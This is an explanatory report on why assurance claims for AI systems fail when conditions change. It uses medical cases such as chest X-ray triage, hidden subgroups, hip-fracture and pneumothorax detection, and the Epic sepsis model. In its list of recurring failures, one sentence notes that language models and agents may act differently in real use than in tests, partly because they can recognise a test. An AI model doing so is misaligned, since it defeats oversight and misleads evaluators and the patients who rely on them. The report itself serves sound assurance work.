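# Common failures in assuring AI systems when conditions change

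## What AI assurance claims, and how changed conditions undermine it

AI assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that an AI system is acceptable for a stated use. Hospitals, nuclear regulators, armed forces and ship operators need this justification before they let a system influence decisions that can injure people. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and every test is done under particular conditions, such as with certain patients, machines or staff. Those conditions change after deployment. The claim may then become false, or the evidence may no longer support it, while the system keeps running under the original approval.

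Software that reads chest X-rays is one example. Chest X-rays account for around 40% of diagnostic imaging, and the United Kingdom has a 30% shortfall in radiologists (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). A tool that separated normal films from abnormal ones would free radiologists for the difficult cases. Suppose that a hospital buys such a tool and tries it on 5,000 of its own films from the previous year. The tool misses 15 of the 1,500 films that show something abnormal.

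### What an assurance claim contains

"The tool found 99% of the abnormal films" is the result of a past test. An assurance claim about the same tool might be "The hospital is 95% confident that version 2 of the software will miss no more than 2% of abnormal films when it sorts adult films from the hospital's two fixed machines by urgency for a radiologist." This claim includes a system, a use, the conditions, an acceptable failure rate and a degree of confidence. If any of the five is missing, nobody can tell what would prove the claim wrong.

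It is easy to confuse a tool's failure rate with confidence in that rate, which depends on the evidence. A test with 100 abnormal films and a test with 10,000 might both show a miss rate of 1%, but the larger test justifies far more confidence that the true rate is close to 1%. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) makes the same distinction between the property being assured, which can be a statement of probability, and the confidence in it, which is expressed by the uncertainty in its measurement.

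Critical uses need much stronger claims than this. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will cause certain harms very rarely or not at all, where "rarely" might mean no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to act). They associate weak assurance with failure rates of about one in a thousand, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion, though they call these allocations speculative. The strong level is the order of magnitude required for fatal aircraft accidents. The X-ray tool missed 15 abnormalities in 5,000 films, or three in a thousand, so if every miss did harm, the tool would fall short even of weak assurance. Testing alone can seldom supply the evidence for the higher levels.

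The tool may still be acceptable, because radiologists miss things too. Nash and colleagues propose that a tool working without radiologists should at least meet the professional standards for human reporting. The acceptable miss rate therefore depends on how bad the harm is and on what the hospital would do without the tool.

Bloomfield and Rushby also require that later experience be highly likely to confirm the claim, which makes every assurance claim partly a forecast. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US defence framework, includes this forecast in its standard wording, which requires the system to achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope" and "throughout its lifecycle". A test result from one month in one hospital cannot establish either condition without further argument.

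An assurance case is the written form of that argument, linking the claim to its evidence and assumptions. *AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a company that sells assurance services, gives the example of an autonomous ship. The claim that the ship can navigate safely in fog rests on two narrower claims, that its vision model copes with reduced visibility and that its navigation system remains robust in those conditions. Each needs its own evidence from trials, simulations or monitoring logs. The X-ray tool would need a narrower claim that next year's films will resemble last year's, which testing on last year's films cannot support.

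### Why a test set gives the risk under one distribution only

For a single kind of harm, engineers usually take risk to be severity multiplied by frequency. The statistical definition adds up that product over every case that can occur. Let *x* be a film, *y* the correct answer for it and f(*x*) the tool's output. The loss L(f(*x*), *y*) is a number for the harm that follows from giving that output when *y* is correct. A distribution P specifies how often each pair of film and correct answer occurs in a given setting. The risk under P is the expected loss:

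R(P) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) · L(f(*x*), *y*), summed over all pairs.

Nobody knows P exactly, so developers estimate the risk from a held-out test set, a sample from P that they keep apart from the training data. The average loss on the sample approaches R(P) as the sample grows. If a missed abnormality counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the hospital's test gives an estimated risk of 0.3%, and the true value probably lies between 0.2% and 0.5%. This estimate is reliable only if the test films don't influence development. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that developers often reuse the same test films through many rounds of development. Information about those films then leaks into the tool and makes the estimated risk too low.

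Now let the hospital buy a mobile machine that produces a tenth of next year's films, none of which resemble anything in the test. Call the new distribution Q. If the other nine tenths stay as they were, then

R(Q) = 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × *r*,

where *r* is the risk on mobile films. If three in ten of those films show disease, *r* could be anything from 0 to 30%, so R(Q) lies somewhere between 0.27% and 3.27%. The upper figure is more than ten times the tested risk. Another 50,000 films from the old machines would narrow the estimate of R(P) and leave *r* exactly as unknown as before.

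Castro and colleagues state that performance under the new distribution can be arbitrarily poor if nothing limits how much it differs from the old one. They add that films arriving after deployment have no ground truth (confirmed correct answers), so the hospital may be unable to measure R(Q) directly. Any inference from P to Q has to assume that something stayed the same.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

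A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to build or test a system and that of the data it receives in use. The standard kinds of shift differ in what is assumed to stay constant.

In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not. If the hospital opens a clinic for older patients, more films show ageing chests, but the correct reading of each film stays the same. In symbols, P(*x*) ≠ Q(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) = Q(*y* | *x*), where the bar means "given". The old test is still partly useful, because an analyst can multiply the loss on each test film by Q(*x*)/P(*x*) to give more weight to the kinds of film that are now more common. The method fails for kinds of film that the old test never included, such as those from the mobile machine, because there is no old loss to reweight.

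In **label shift**, the correct answers change in frequency, but cases with the same answer look the same as before: P(*y*) ≠ Q(*y*) while P(*x* | *y*) = Q(*x* | *y*). Suppose the hospital begins to take referrals from a chest clinic, and the share of abnormal films rises from 30% to 60%. The tool still flags 99% of abnormal films and still labels, say, half of the normal ones "normal". (Nash and colleagues report studies in which such tools, tuned for use without a radiologist, passed between 28% and 67% of normal films.) Its error rate on each kind of film is unchanged, but its "normal" labels are much less reliable. Before the change, it labelled 353 of every 1,000 films "normal", and 3 of those labels were wrong, or one in 118. Afterwards it labels 206 "normal", and 6 are wrong, or one in 34.

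**Concept shift** is a change in the correct answer for a given input, written P(*y* | *x*) ≠ Q(*y* | *x*). For example, "normal" has no standard definition for chest X-rays. One study that Nash and colleagues cite excluded every chronic change and anatomical variant from "normal", and used "unremarkable" for films with minor, insignificant findings. If the hospital moves from a loose definition to a strict one, a film with an old healed scar changes from normal to abnormal. The tool still gives the same output, which is now wrong. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, consider this the most severe kind of shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy unless someone can specify how the definitions changed, and the hospital may have to relabel its films.

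Real changes seldom fit one of these definitions neatly. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model whose developers trained it mostly on older patients in a high-resolution research scanner, then moved it to ordinary clinical scanners, so patients, tumour types and image quality all changed together. Abdelsamea and colleagues list scanner differences under covariate shift, but Castro and colleagues call them acquisition shift, because the scanner alters how the same anatomy appears in the image. The classification matters because it affects whether old results can be reweighted to suit the new conditions. If a new machine blurs a faint nodule until the image looks clear, images that look clear no longer have the same correct answers as before, and reweighting the old results as though this were covariate shift will produce a falsely reassuring number.

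### Changes in the world, in the system and in its use

The types of shift describe how the data changes, but not where the change began. The origin matters because different people are in a position to notice different changes. A change can begin in the distribution, the system or the loss, all of which appear in the formula for risk.

A change in the world can alter the distribution of the data an AI system receives, even if nobody changes the software. In one US hospital, COVID-19 cases altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Daily alerts from a sepsis algorithm rose by 43% while actual sepsis cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm, according to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

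When a change in the system replaces f, the old test describes a product that the hospital no longer runs. People overlook such changes when no code is involved. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) paraphrases the company's initial analysis: it had validated its last code release in February and had released only data that night. CrowdStrike's product was conventional software. Data determines most of a machine-learning system's behaviour, so the same oversight there could be more harmful.

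A change in use can raise the risk even when the films and the software stay the same, because the same error now does more damage. While the X-ray tool only sorts films by urgency, a radiologist eventually reads the ones it wrongly passed. If the hospital let the tool issue final reports, a film with a missed tumour would be reported as normal. UK rules currently forbid this, since a human operator must sign each report. Shaw argues that the required confidence should rise with the degree of automation and the consequences of failure, and observes that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, identifies one way this happens: people overestimate what an AI system understands and extend it to tasks for which nobody has assured it. Use can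 also alter the distribution, since clinicians may change their practice once a new algorithm arrives, as *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* notes.

The boundary between a system and the outside world depends on who draws it. The company that sells the X-ray tool sees the hospital's scanner as part of the outside world, while the hospital sees the scanner and tool as one system. Each can reasonably assume that the other is responsible for handling a scanner replacement. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many failures of complex systems to boundaries drawn too narrowly.

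### Operating envelope and authorised use

Two limits are meant to keep the use of a system within what its evidence covers. The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which people have tested and approved the system. For the X-ray tool, these are adult patients, two named machines and one definition of "normal". Authorised use is what a responsible person or body has approved, for stated purposes and conditions. The X-ray tool is authorised to sort films by urgency for a radiologist. A hospital can breach one limit without breaching the other. If it sorts films from the mobile machine, the purpose is still approved but the films are outside the operating envelope. Using the tool to issue final reports on films from the fixed machines breaches the authorisation, even though the images have not changed.

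The envelope is harder to write down for AI than for conventional software. Adelard points out that AI components usually have training data in place of a complete specification. A hospital can list scanner models and age limits, but not every feature of a film that affects the tool's output, so some films will fall outside the envelope without breaking any written condition.

A change in conditions removes the justification for an assurance claim, so the system's owner needs new evidence or a reason why the old evidence still applies. The change does not necessarily mean that the system has begun to fail. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats decline over time as a risk rather than an inevitability, and some shifts make the task easier.

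### How the failures compound

Seven failures recur when conditions change. An average score can hide poor performance on a subgroup, a set of cases with something in common. A summary metric can hold steady while severe errors replace mild ones. Ordinary test sets contain too few rare, severe cases to show how the system handles them. Developers treat results on past data as a forecast of future performance. Language models and agents may behave differently in real use than in tests, in part because some models can recognise a test. Monitoring for drift, which is shift that arises over time after deployment, can miss harmful changes, especially where ground truth comes late or never. Organisations keep a system in authorised use after a change that nobody has assessed.

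These failures do more damage together, because each can remove the check that would have exposed another. Suppose the X-ray tool misses far more disease in patients who are X-rayed sitting because they are too frail to stand. The test included few such patients, so the overall miss rate was still 1%. A year later the hospital merges with a rehabilitation centre, and seated films become common. The hospital tracks the share of films that the tool labels normal, but a few dozen extra misses among thousands of films barely change that share.

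Suppose the rules have since changed and the tool now issues reports itself. Radiologists no longer read the films it passes, so Nash and colleagues warn that the usual audits of disagreement between readers are no longer available. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the "normal" films. This would help, but a small sample could easily contain none of the missed cases. The assurance case still describes the old patient mix. DNV reports that teams who maintain these documents by hand often update them only sporadically.

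The merger prompts no review because the product and its purpose are still the ones named in the approval. If the original test had reported a separate miss rate for films of seated patients, the hospital could have excluded those films from the envelope and sent the first ones from the rehabilitation centre to a radiologist.

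## How an average score hides subgroups on which a system fails

An average score is a weighted sum. If the cases in a test divide into subgroups that do not overlap, then

overall score = Σ (subgroup's share of the cases × score on that subgroup), summed over all subgroups.

A small subgroup adds little to the overall score, so a system can do very badly on it and still have an excellent overall score. The hospital's system could therefore have an overall miss rate of 1% while missing many cases among the frail patients who were X-rayed sitting. The overall score can also change when the subgroups' shares of the cases change, even if the system performs exactly as before on every subgroup.

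### A worked example with hip fractures

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measures how far subgroup scores can differ from the average. One of the systems it examines is a neural network that detects hip fractures in pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network's sensitivity, the share of fractures it detected, was 98.1% across 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by how visible they were, and sensitivity on the 38 subtle ones was only 90.0%.

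Subtle fractures made up 6% of the fractures in this test. If the network missed 10% of them and 1.9% of all fractures, it must have missed about 1.4% of the others. Suppose the hospital then runs the network only on the pelvic X-rays that emergency doctors find unclear, instead of on all of them, and subtle fractures rise to 40% of the fractures.

| Fractures | Miss rate | Share in the test | Missed per 1,000 fractures | Share after the change | Missed per 1,000 fractures |
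|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 10% | 6% | 6 | 40% | 40 |
| All others | 1.4% | 94% | 13 | 60% | 8 |
| Total | | 100% | 19 | 100% | 48 |

The overall miss rate goes from 1.9% to about 4.8%, although nobody has touched the network.

A change in the shares of subtle and other fractures can also hide a real decline in performance. Suppose the hospital later returns to running the network on every film, and at the same time installs an update that makes the network worse. It now misses 15% of subtle fractures and 2% of the others, but the overall miss rate falls from 4.8% to 2.8% because subtle fractures are again only 6% of the total. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who followed only the overall rate would conclude that the update had helped.

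The hip figures are imprecise because the 90.0% comes from only 38 fractures, of which the network missed about four. A 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from roughly 4% to 24%, so the overall miss rate after the change could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 10%. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the network missed subtle fractures at the overall rate of 1.9%, it would miss four or more out of 38 in fewer than one test in a hundred. The published results are also slightly inconsistent. The detection rates for subtle, mildly, moderately and severely displaced fractures average 98.8% when weighted by their counts, not 98.1%. On those figures the miss rate would rise from 1.2% to 4.4%, which supports much the same conclusion.

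A more precise estimate requires many more cases. To know the miss rate on subtle fractures to within three percentage points, the hospital would need nearly 400 of them. Subtle fractures make up only 6% of the total, so it would have to collect about 6,500 fractures.

### Hidden stratification

The hospital can do this sum only if someone has labelled the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its measured performance and the patients who depend on it. Medical data is prone to this because its labels are coarse. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours, whether in the centre of the lung or at its edge, and these can look quite different on a scan.

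Their most serious example concerns pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The researchers took an existing network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, which were labelled for 14 conditions but not for drains. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the test X-rays for drains and scored those with and without drains separately.

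The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random film with the disease above a random film without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Among the films that the network flagged, 90% of those with a drain showed a pneumothorax, compared with 60% of those without one. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so most of the evidence for the network's skill came from patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. An emergency department would want the network to find untreated cases, which can be fatal.

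The three AUC figures are not fully consistent. If the researchers had compared both subgroups with the same disease-free films, an 80/20 weighting would give an overall AUC of 0.91, and the paper does not explain why the reported figure differs. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is too wide for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

The likely cause is a spurious correlation, in which a feature accompanies the correct answer in the training data but has no reliable connection with it. A drain is easy to see and usually means pneumothorax, so a network can score well by detecting drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name three other conditions that lead to poor performance on a subgroup: it is rare, its distinguishing features are subtle, or its labels are poor.

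A system can perform poorly even on a large subgroup. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, but the original labels marked only 60% of cases of the disease as abnormal. The AUC for this disease was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases but had an AUC of 0.98, because metal is easy to see. The researchers doubt that the poor result on joint disease matters clinically, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. Interpreting a subgroup's score therefore requires considering how much harm an error in that subgroup would do.

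### When the best model on average is worse for most cases

Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that models with higher accuracy on data from the same sources as their training data also tend to have higher accuracy on data from elsewhere. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because the two accuracies lie close to a rising line on a graph. A hospital that cannot label its subgroups might rely on it. If the pattern held for every kind of patient, the hospital could simply buy the model with the best average accuracy. However, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argues that the pattern is often a product of averaging.

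Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. Model A is more accurate than model B on familiar data. At a new hospital, A is right on 80% of the films in one group and B on 82%. This group makes up 77% of all films. On the remaining 23%, A is right 90% of the time and B 70%. Overall, A scores 82% and B 79%, although B is more accurate on the group that contains more than three quarters of the films.

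Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such groups in several public test collections. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on films from four collections to separate those with any abnormal finding from those with none. The models varied in architecture, initial training and settings. The team measured each model's accuracy on unused films from the same four collections. They then ran every model on 71,433 films from a fifth collection, made at a different institution, and recorded which films each model classified correctly.

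They next searched the new films with a method they call OODSelect (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning data from elsewhere). They first fix the size of the subset, say 55,000 films, and give every film a weight between 0 and 1. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the weighted films, while a penalty keeps the total weight near 55,000. At the end, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and the films with weights near 1 form the subset. Finally, the researchers recalculate the correlation with models not used in the search.

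A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together along a straight line, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. For the chest X-rays, the paper reports a correlation of 0.86 over the whole new collection but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected films, so the other 16,433 films produced the upward trend in the average. The negative trend is stronger in smaller subsets, at −0.83 for 50,000 films, and disappears at 60,000.

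The extent varies a great deal between collections. The next table gives the largest subset in each collection that the researchers identify as having a clearly negative trend, defined as a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The correlations come from the paper's detailed results, where the chest X-ray subset has a weaker value of −0.46 with a standard error of 0.14. The last column uses only the rank order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

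| Collection | Cases | Selected subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon) | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
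| Tumour slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon) | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues state that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. That is fair for the chest X-rays and the comments, but on the sketches and the slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation for the same subset is positive, so a few unusual models may have caused the negative trend there.

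### Whether the search produced its own result

Searching 71,433 films for a negative correlation may turn up a meaningless one. The paper includes several checks against this, some stronger than others.

The most useful safeguard is that the researchers chose the films with one set of models and calculated the final correlations with another. If the search had only exploited chance patterns in particular models, the trend should have vanished in the new ones. It persisted, and in the chest X-rays it did so even when the two sets of models came from different families of architecture, though its strength changed. But the researchers used the same films for selection and testing, so the result does not establish that next year's films from that hospital would contain a similar subset.

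Random subsets of 55,000 chest films gave a correlation of 0.84, so using fewer films does not by itself reverse the trend.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the search simply collected difficult or wrongly labelled films. To test this, the team selected the films that the models misclassified most often. At 55,000 chest films this gave 0.84, far from the search's result. At 7,500 films it gave −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the search, so difficulty may explain part of the effect in smaller subsets. For the slides from hospital 5, the two methods gave almost the same value at 5,000 images (−0.44 for difficulty and −0.43 for the search). The evidence against this explanation is therefore convincing for the large chest X-ray subset but weak for hospital 5.

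The subsets also have some internal consistency. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than they would by chance, even though the researchers selected each one independently. In the chest X-rays, a label for "other" conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected films and 61% of the whole collection. This seven-point difference is evidence of structure, but a hospital couldn't use it to work out which patients to worry about.

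A negative correlation only describes how models compare with each other, so the model with the best average score is not necessarily bad on the subset. On the tumour slides, every model still did better than chance on the selected images. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Correlations of −0.3 or −0.5 support a milder claim, that models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on the subset, with many exceptions.

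Even the milder claim undermines any argument in an assurance case that a model will suit the new site because the supplier chose it as the most accurate of many candidates. A hospital can hardly run the search itself, because it would need hundreds or thousands of comparable models as well as correct answers for its own films. The researchers have released their subsets, which developers can use as extra tests.

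### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

The most direct repair is to add the missing labels, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. An expert lists the subgroups that matter and labels them in the test set, but not in the much larger training set. A professional body could agree on the list in advance, so that every supplier reports scores for the same subgroups. A hospital could then put its own share of patients in each subgroup into the formula. But experts can list only the subgroups they think of, and the list goes out of date when a new treatment leaves a new mark on the images. It may also be impossible to label every combination of diagnosis, age, equipment and image quality.

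In an error audit, someone looks through the system's mistakes for a pattern. The radiologist found the problem with chest drains this way, though nobody had listed it in advance. An audit needs less labelling, but it depends on what the auditor notices. A rare subgroup with a very high error rate may account for only two or three of the errors, too few for the auditor to see a pattern.

Clustering automates part of this work. A program groups the test images by their features inside the network, and a person then examines the groups with high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, dividing the cases of a disease into two to five clusters. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have spotted them. The method failed on the limb X-rays because the two clusters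 had similar rates of hardware (26% and 29%) and degenerative disease (8% and 12%).

Newer methods are better, at least at finding groups with low scores. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted a method called DOMINO. They described each image using features from CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, and added the outputs of the medical model under test. They sorted the images into 15 subgroups by statistical similarity. The sorting doesn't require the correct answer for each image, so a hospital could apply it to unlabelled images, though it would still need correct answers to score the groups.

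The researchers first tested the method on a problem whose answer they knew. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, and made each mark more common in X-rays with the disease. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the larger performance gap that the tags caused. The method exposed this gap without information about either mark.

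On unaltered chest X-rays, a model for detecting enlarged hearts was repeatedly found to be less than 60% accurate on some subgroups, while its accuracy on most was near 90%. A conventional analysis by 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, found no such weak subgroups. This is good evidence that missing metadata matters, because a hospital could report results for every attribute it records and still overlook the largest failures.

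The method found a group of 738 images of skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which the model's accuracy was only 5%. The model must therefore have called at least 680 or so harmless lesions malignant, so most of its errors were false alarms. The accuracy figure does not measure how many of the 17 cancers the model caught.

Such results call for caution because the method sorts images partly by the model's own outputs, which the researchers weighted heavily for the skin lesions. If most lesions are harmless, a group made up largely of lesions that the model called malignant will almost inevitably have low accuracy because of how it was formed. Bissoto and colleagues limited this risk by increasing the weight only until the groups began to lose coherence, and by fitting the groups on one set of images and scoring them on another. But there is no complete list of the hidden subgroups in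 real images, so nobody can say how many the method missed.

A discovered group also needs a description before anyone can act on it. The skin groups matched visible traits such as the colour and area of the lesion, but the chest groups matched none of the recorded attributes well. Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe their selected subsets and got inconsistent answers, including "extreme weather conditions" for the collection of sketches. A hospital can now use subgroup discovery to learn that a system fails on some kind of film, but a radiologist still has to work out which kind, and some films may have no description that a person would recognise.

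### Judging a model by its worst subgroup

Once the subgroups have labels, a developer can report the lowest subgroup score instead of the average. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for this. Each subgroup's share of cases may change after deployment, and nobody knows the new shares in advance. But a weighted average can never be worse than its worst component, so the worst subgroup's risk is an upper limit on the overall risk, whatever the shares become. In the hip example, if subtle fractures are the worst subgroup, sensitivity cannot fall below 90% however the mix changes. This guarantee requires that the list of subgroups covers every case and that performance within each one stays the same. A new X-ray machine could break both conditions.

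Choosing a model by its overall accuracy can also leave a developer with one that does poorly on its worst group. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and compared rules for deciding when to stop training. On six of the datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 percentage points below the best achievable. On a large set of chest X-rays, the gap was 30.9 points. When they instead stopped at the highest accuracy on the worst class (a class is a possible answer, such as "diseased" or "healthy"), the gap was only 1.8 points on average and 0.4 on the chest X-rays. This rule requires no metadata about patients, so developers have little excuse for selecting on overall accuracy alone.

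The special training methods were less successful. They helped when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class, but gave little benefit when an attribute was uncommon in the training data and none when it was absent.

Raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct. Yang and colleagues count diseased and healthy patients as separate subgroups. Suppose there are 100 diseased patients and 900 healthy ones. One version of a tool detects 60 of the diseased and wrongly flags 40 of the healthy. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and its precision is also 60%, since 60 of its 100 alarms are right. A second version detects 85 and wrongly flags 135, which raises worst-group accuracy to 85% but lowers precision to 39%. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision for any class,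 and they call the trade-off fundamental. Their evidence is a pattern across trained models, so a better model could still improve both. For a given model, though, a hospital that asks only for higher worst-group accuracy may receive a version that gives its radiologists many more false alarms. The balance also depends on the alarm threshold and on how common the disease is.

When subgroup samples are small, the worst score among them is often due to chance. If a tool's true miss rate is 2% in each of 15 subgroups, and each subgroup is tested on 38 diseased patients, then in nearly half of such tests at least one subgroup will show three or more misses, an apparent rate of about 8% or higher. The developer should check a suspicious subgroup on fresh cases before drawing a conclusion. Doing nothing because the sample is small would be equally wrong, since a real problem could also go undetected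 among 38 patients.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives another approach, which measures how badly a model could perform on any subpopulation above a chosen size without naming the subgroups. The user picks a set of attributes *Z*, such as age, race and medical history, and a minimum share α of the population, such as 5%. Let μ(*Z*) be the model's expected loss for people with given values of those attributes. The worst-case loss is the average of μ(*Z*) over the α share of people for whom it is highest.

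Nobody observes μ(*Z*) directly, because each person supplies only one loss. The researchers therefore train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, average the highest predictions, and correct for the second model's errors. This accounts for combinations of attributes that separate tables for age and race would hide. Small samples remain a problem, as the researchers' upper bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to 1/α.

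One test of the method used data from 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between people. Four models for predicting the dose had similar average losses, but for the worst 5% of patients, every model's loss was far higher, up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as the others even for these patients, which is a reason to prefer it, but the high losses are a reason for caution about all four models.

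A second experiment tested whether the worst-case estimate predicts performance on later data. Four models classified land use in satellite images, each with about 60% accuracy on images from before 2014. One model had the lowest average loss, but a different one, based on CLIP, had the best worst-case estimate. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model reached 56% accuracy and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, the CLIP-based model reached 38% and the others 31% to 33%.

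This is a single comparison of four models, and the estimate depends on the choice of attributes. If *Z* leaves out the feature that causes the failures, the estimate will be too optimistic. If *Z* includes every attribute, the worst-case group may be a collection of difficult cases that would never occur together, and every model will look unacceptable. The method also works better for choosing between models than for approving one. The model with the best estimate was the best of the four, but it still misclassified 62% of the African images.

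## How a summary metric can hold steady while harm grows

Even a separate score for every subgroup can conceal a growing harm if the score treats all errors alike. Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, does this. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis. The alarm misses 10 of them and goes off falsely for 50 other patients. After an update, it misses 50 and goes off falsely for 10. Accuracy is 94% both times, although five times as many patients with sepsis now get no warning. An alarm that never went off would score 93%. Weighting errors by severity would reveal the change.

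A composite index averages scores on several tasks, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another. Say a hospital's AI assistant scores 90 on each of four tasks. If an update raises its score for summarising notes to 98 and lowers its score for spotting dangerous drug combinations to 82, the average is still 90.

The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. It doesn't reflect the alert threshold (the risk score at which the system alerts someone) or calibration (how well predicted risk matches actual risk). If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will fall ill. If an update halved every score, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but a system that alerts at 20% would now alert only for patients whose old score was 40% or more.

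Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) found that an opioid risk score from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical records software, had an AUC of 0.815, which they call excellent, but poor calibration. The score underestimated the risk for the patients who came to harm, and its sensitivity across three health systems was very low.

### What happens to alerts when a disease becomes rarer

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Take a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which means that it raises no alert for 95% of the patients without the disease. Its precision is

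precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The table applies this to 10,000 patients at two levels of prevalence.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| Missed patients | 100 | 10 |
| False alerts | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The share of alerts that are correct falls from two in three to fewer than one in six. The AUC can stay the same, because it measures how often the system scores a sick patient above a healthy one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Nurses who get more than five false alerts for every correct one may start to dismiss alerts, and then some of the 90 patients the system detects will also wait too long for treatment.

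When prevalence rises from 1% to 10%, precision improves from 15% to 67%, but the number of missed patients grows from 10 to 100. A manager who followed only AUC and precision would miss this increase in harm, because AUC would stay steady and precision would improve.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's best-known prediction tool uses medical records to score hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

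*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports how the model performed in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught 18% of the cases. Of the model's alerts, 12% were right, so clinicians had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In 183 cases, the model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

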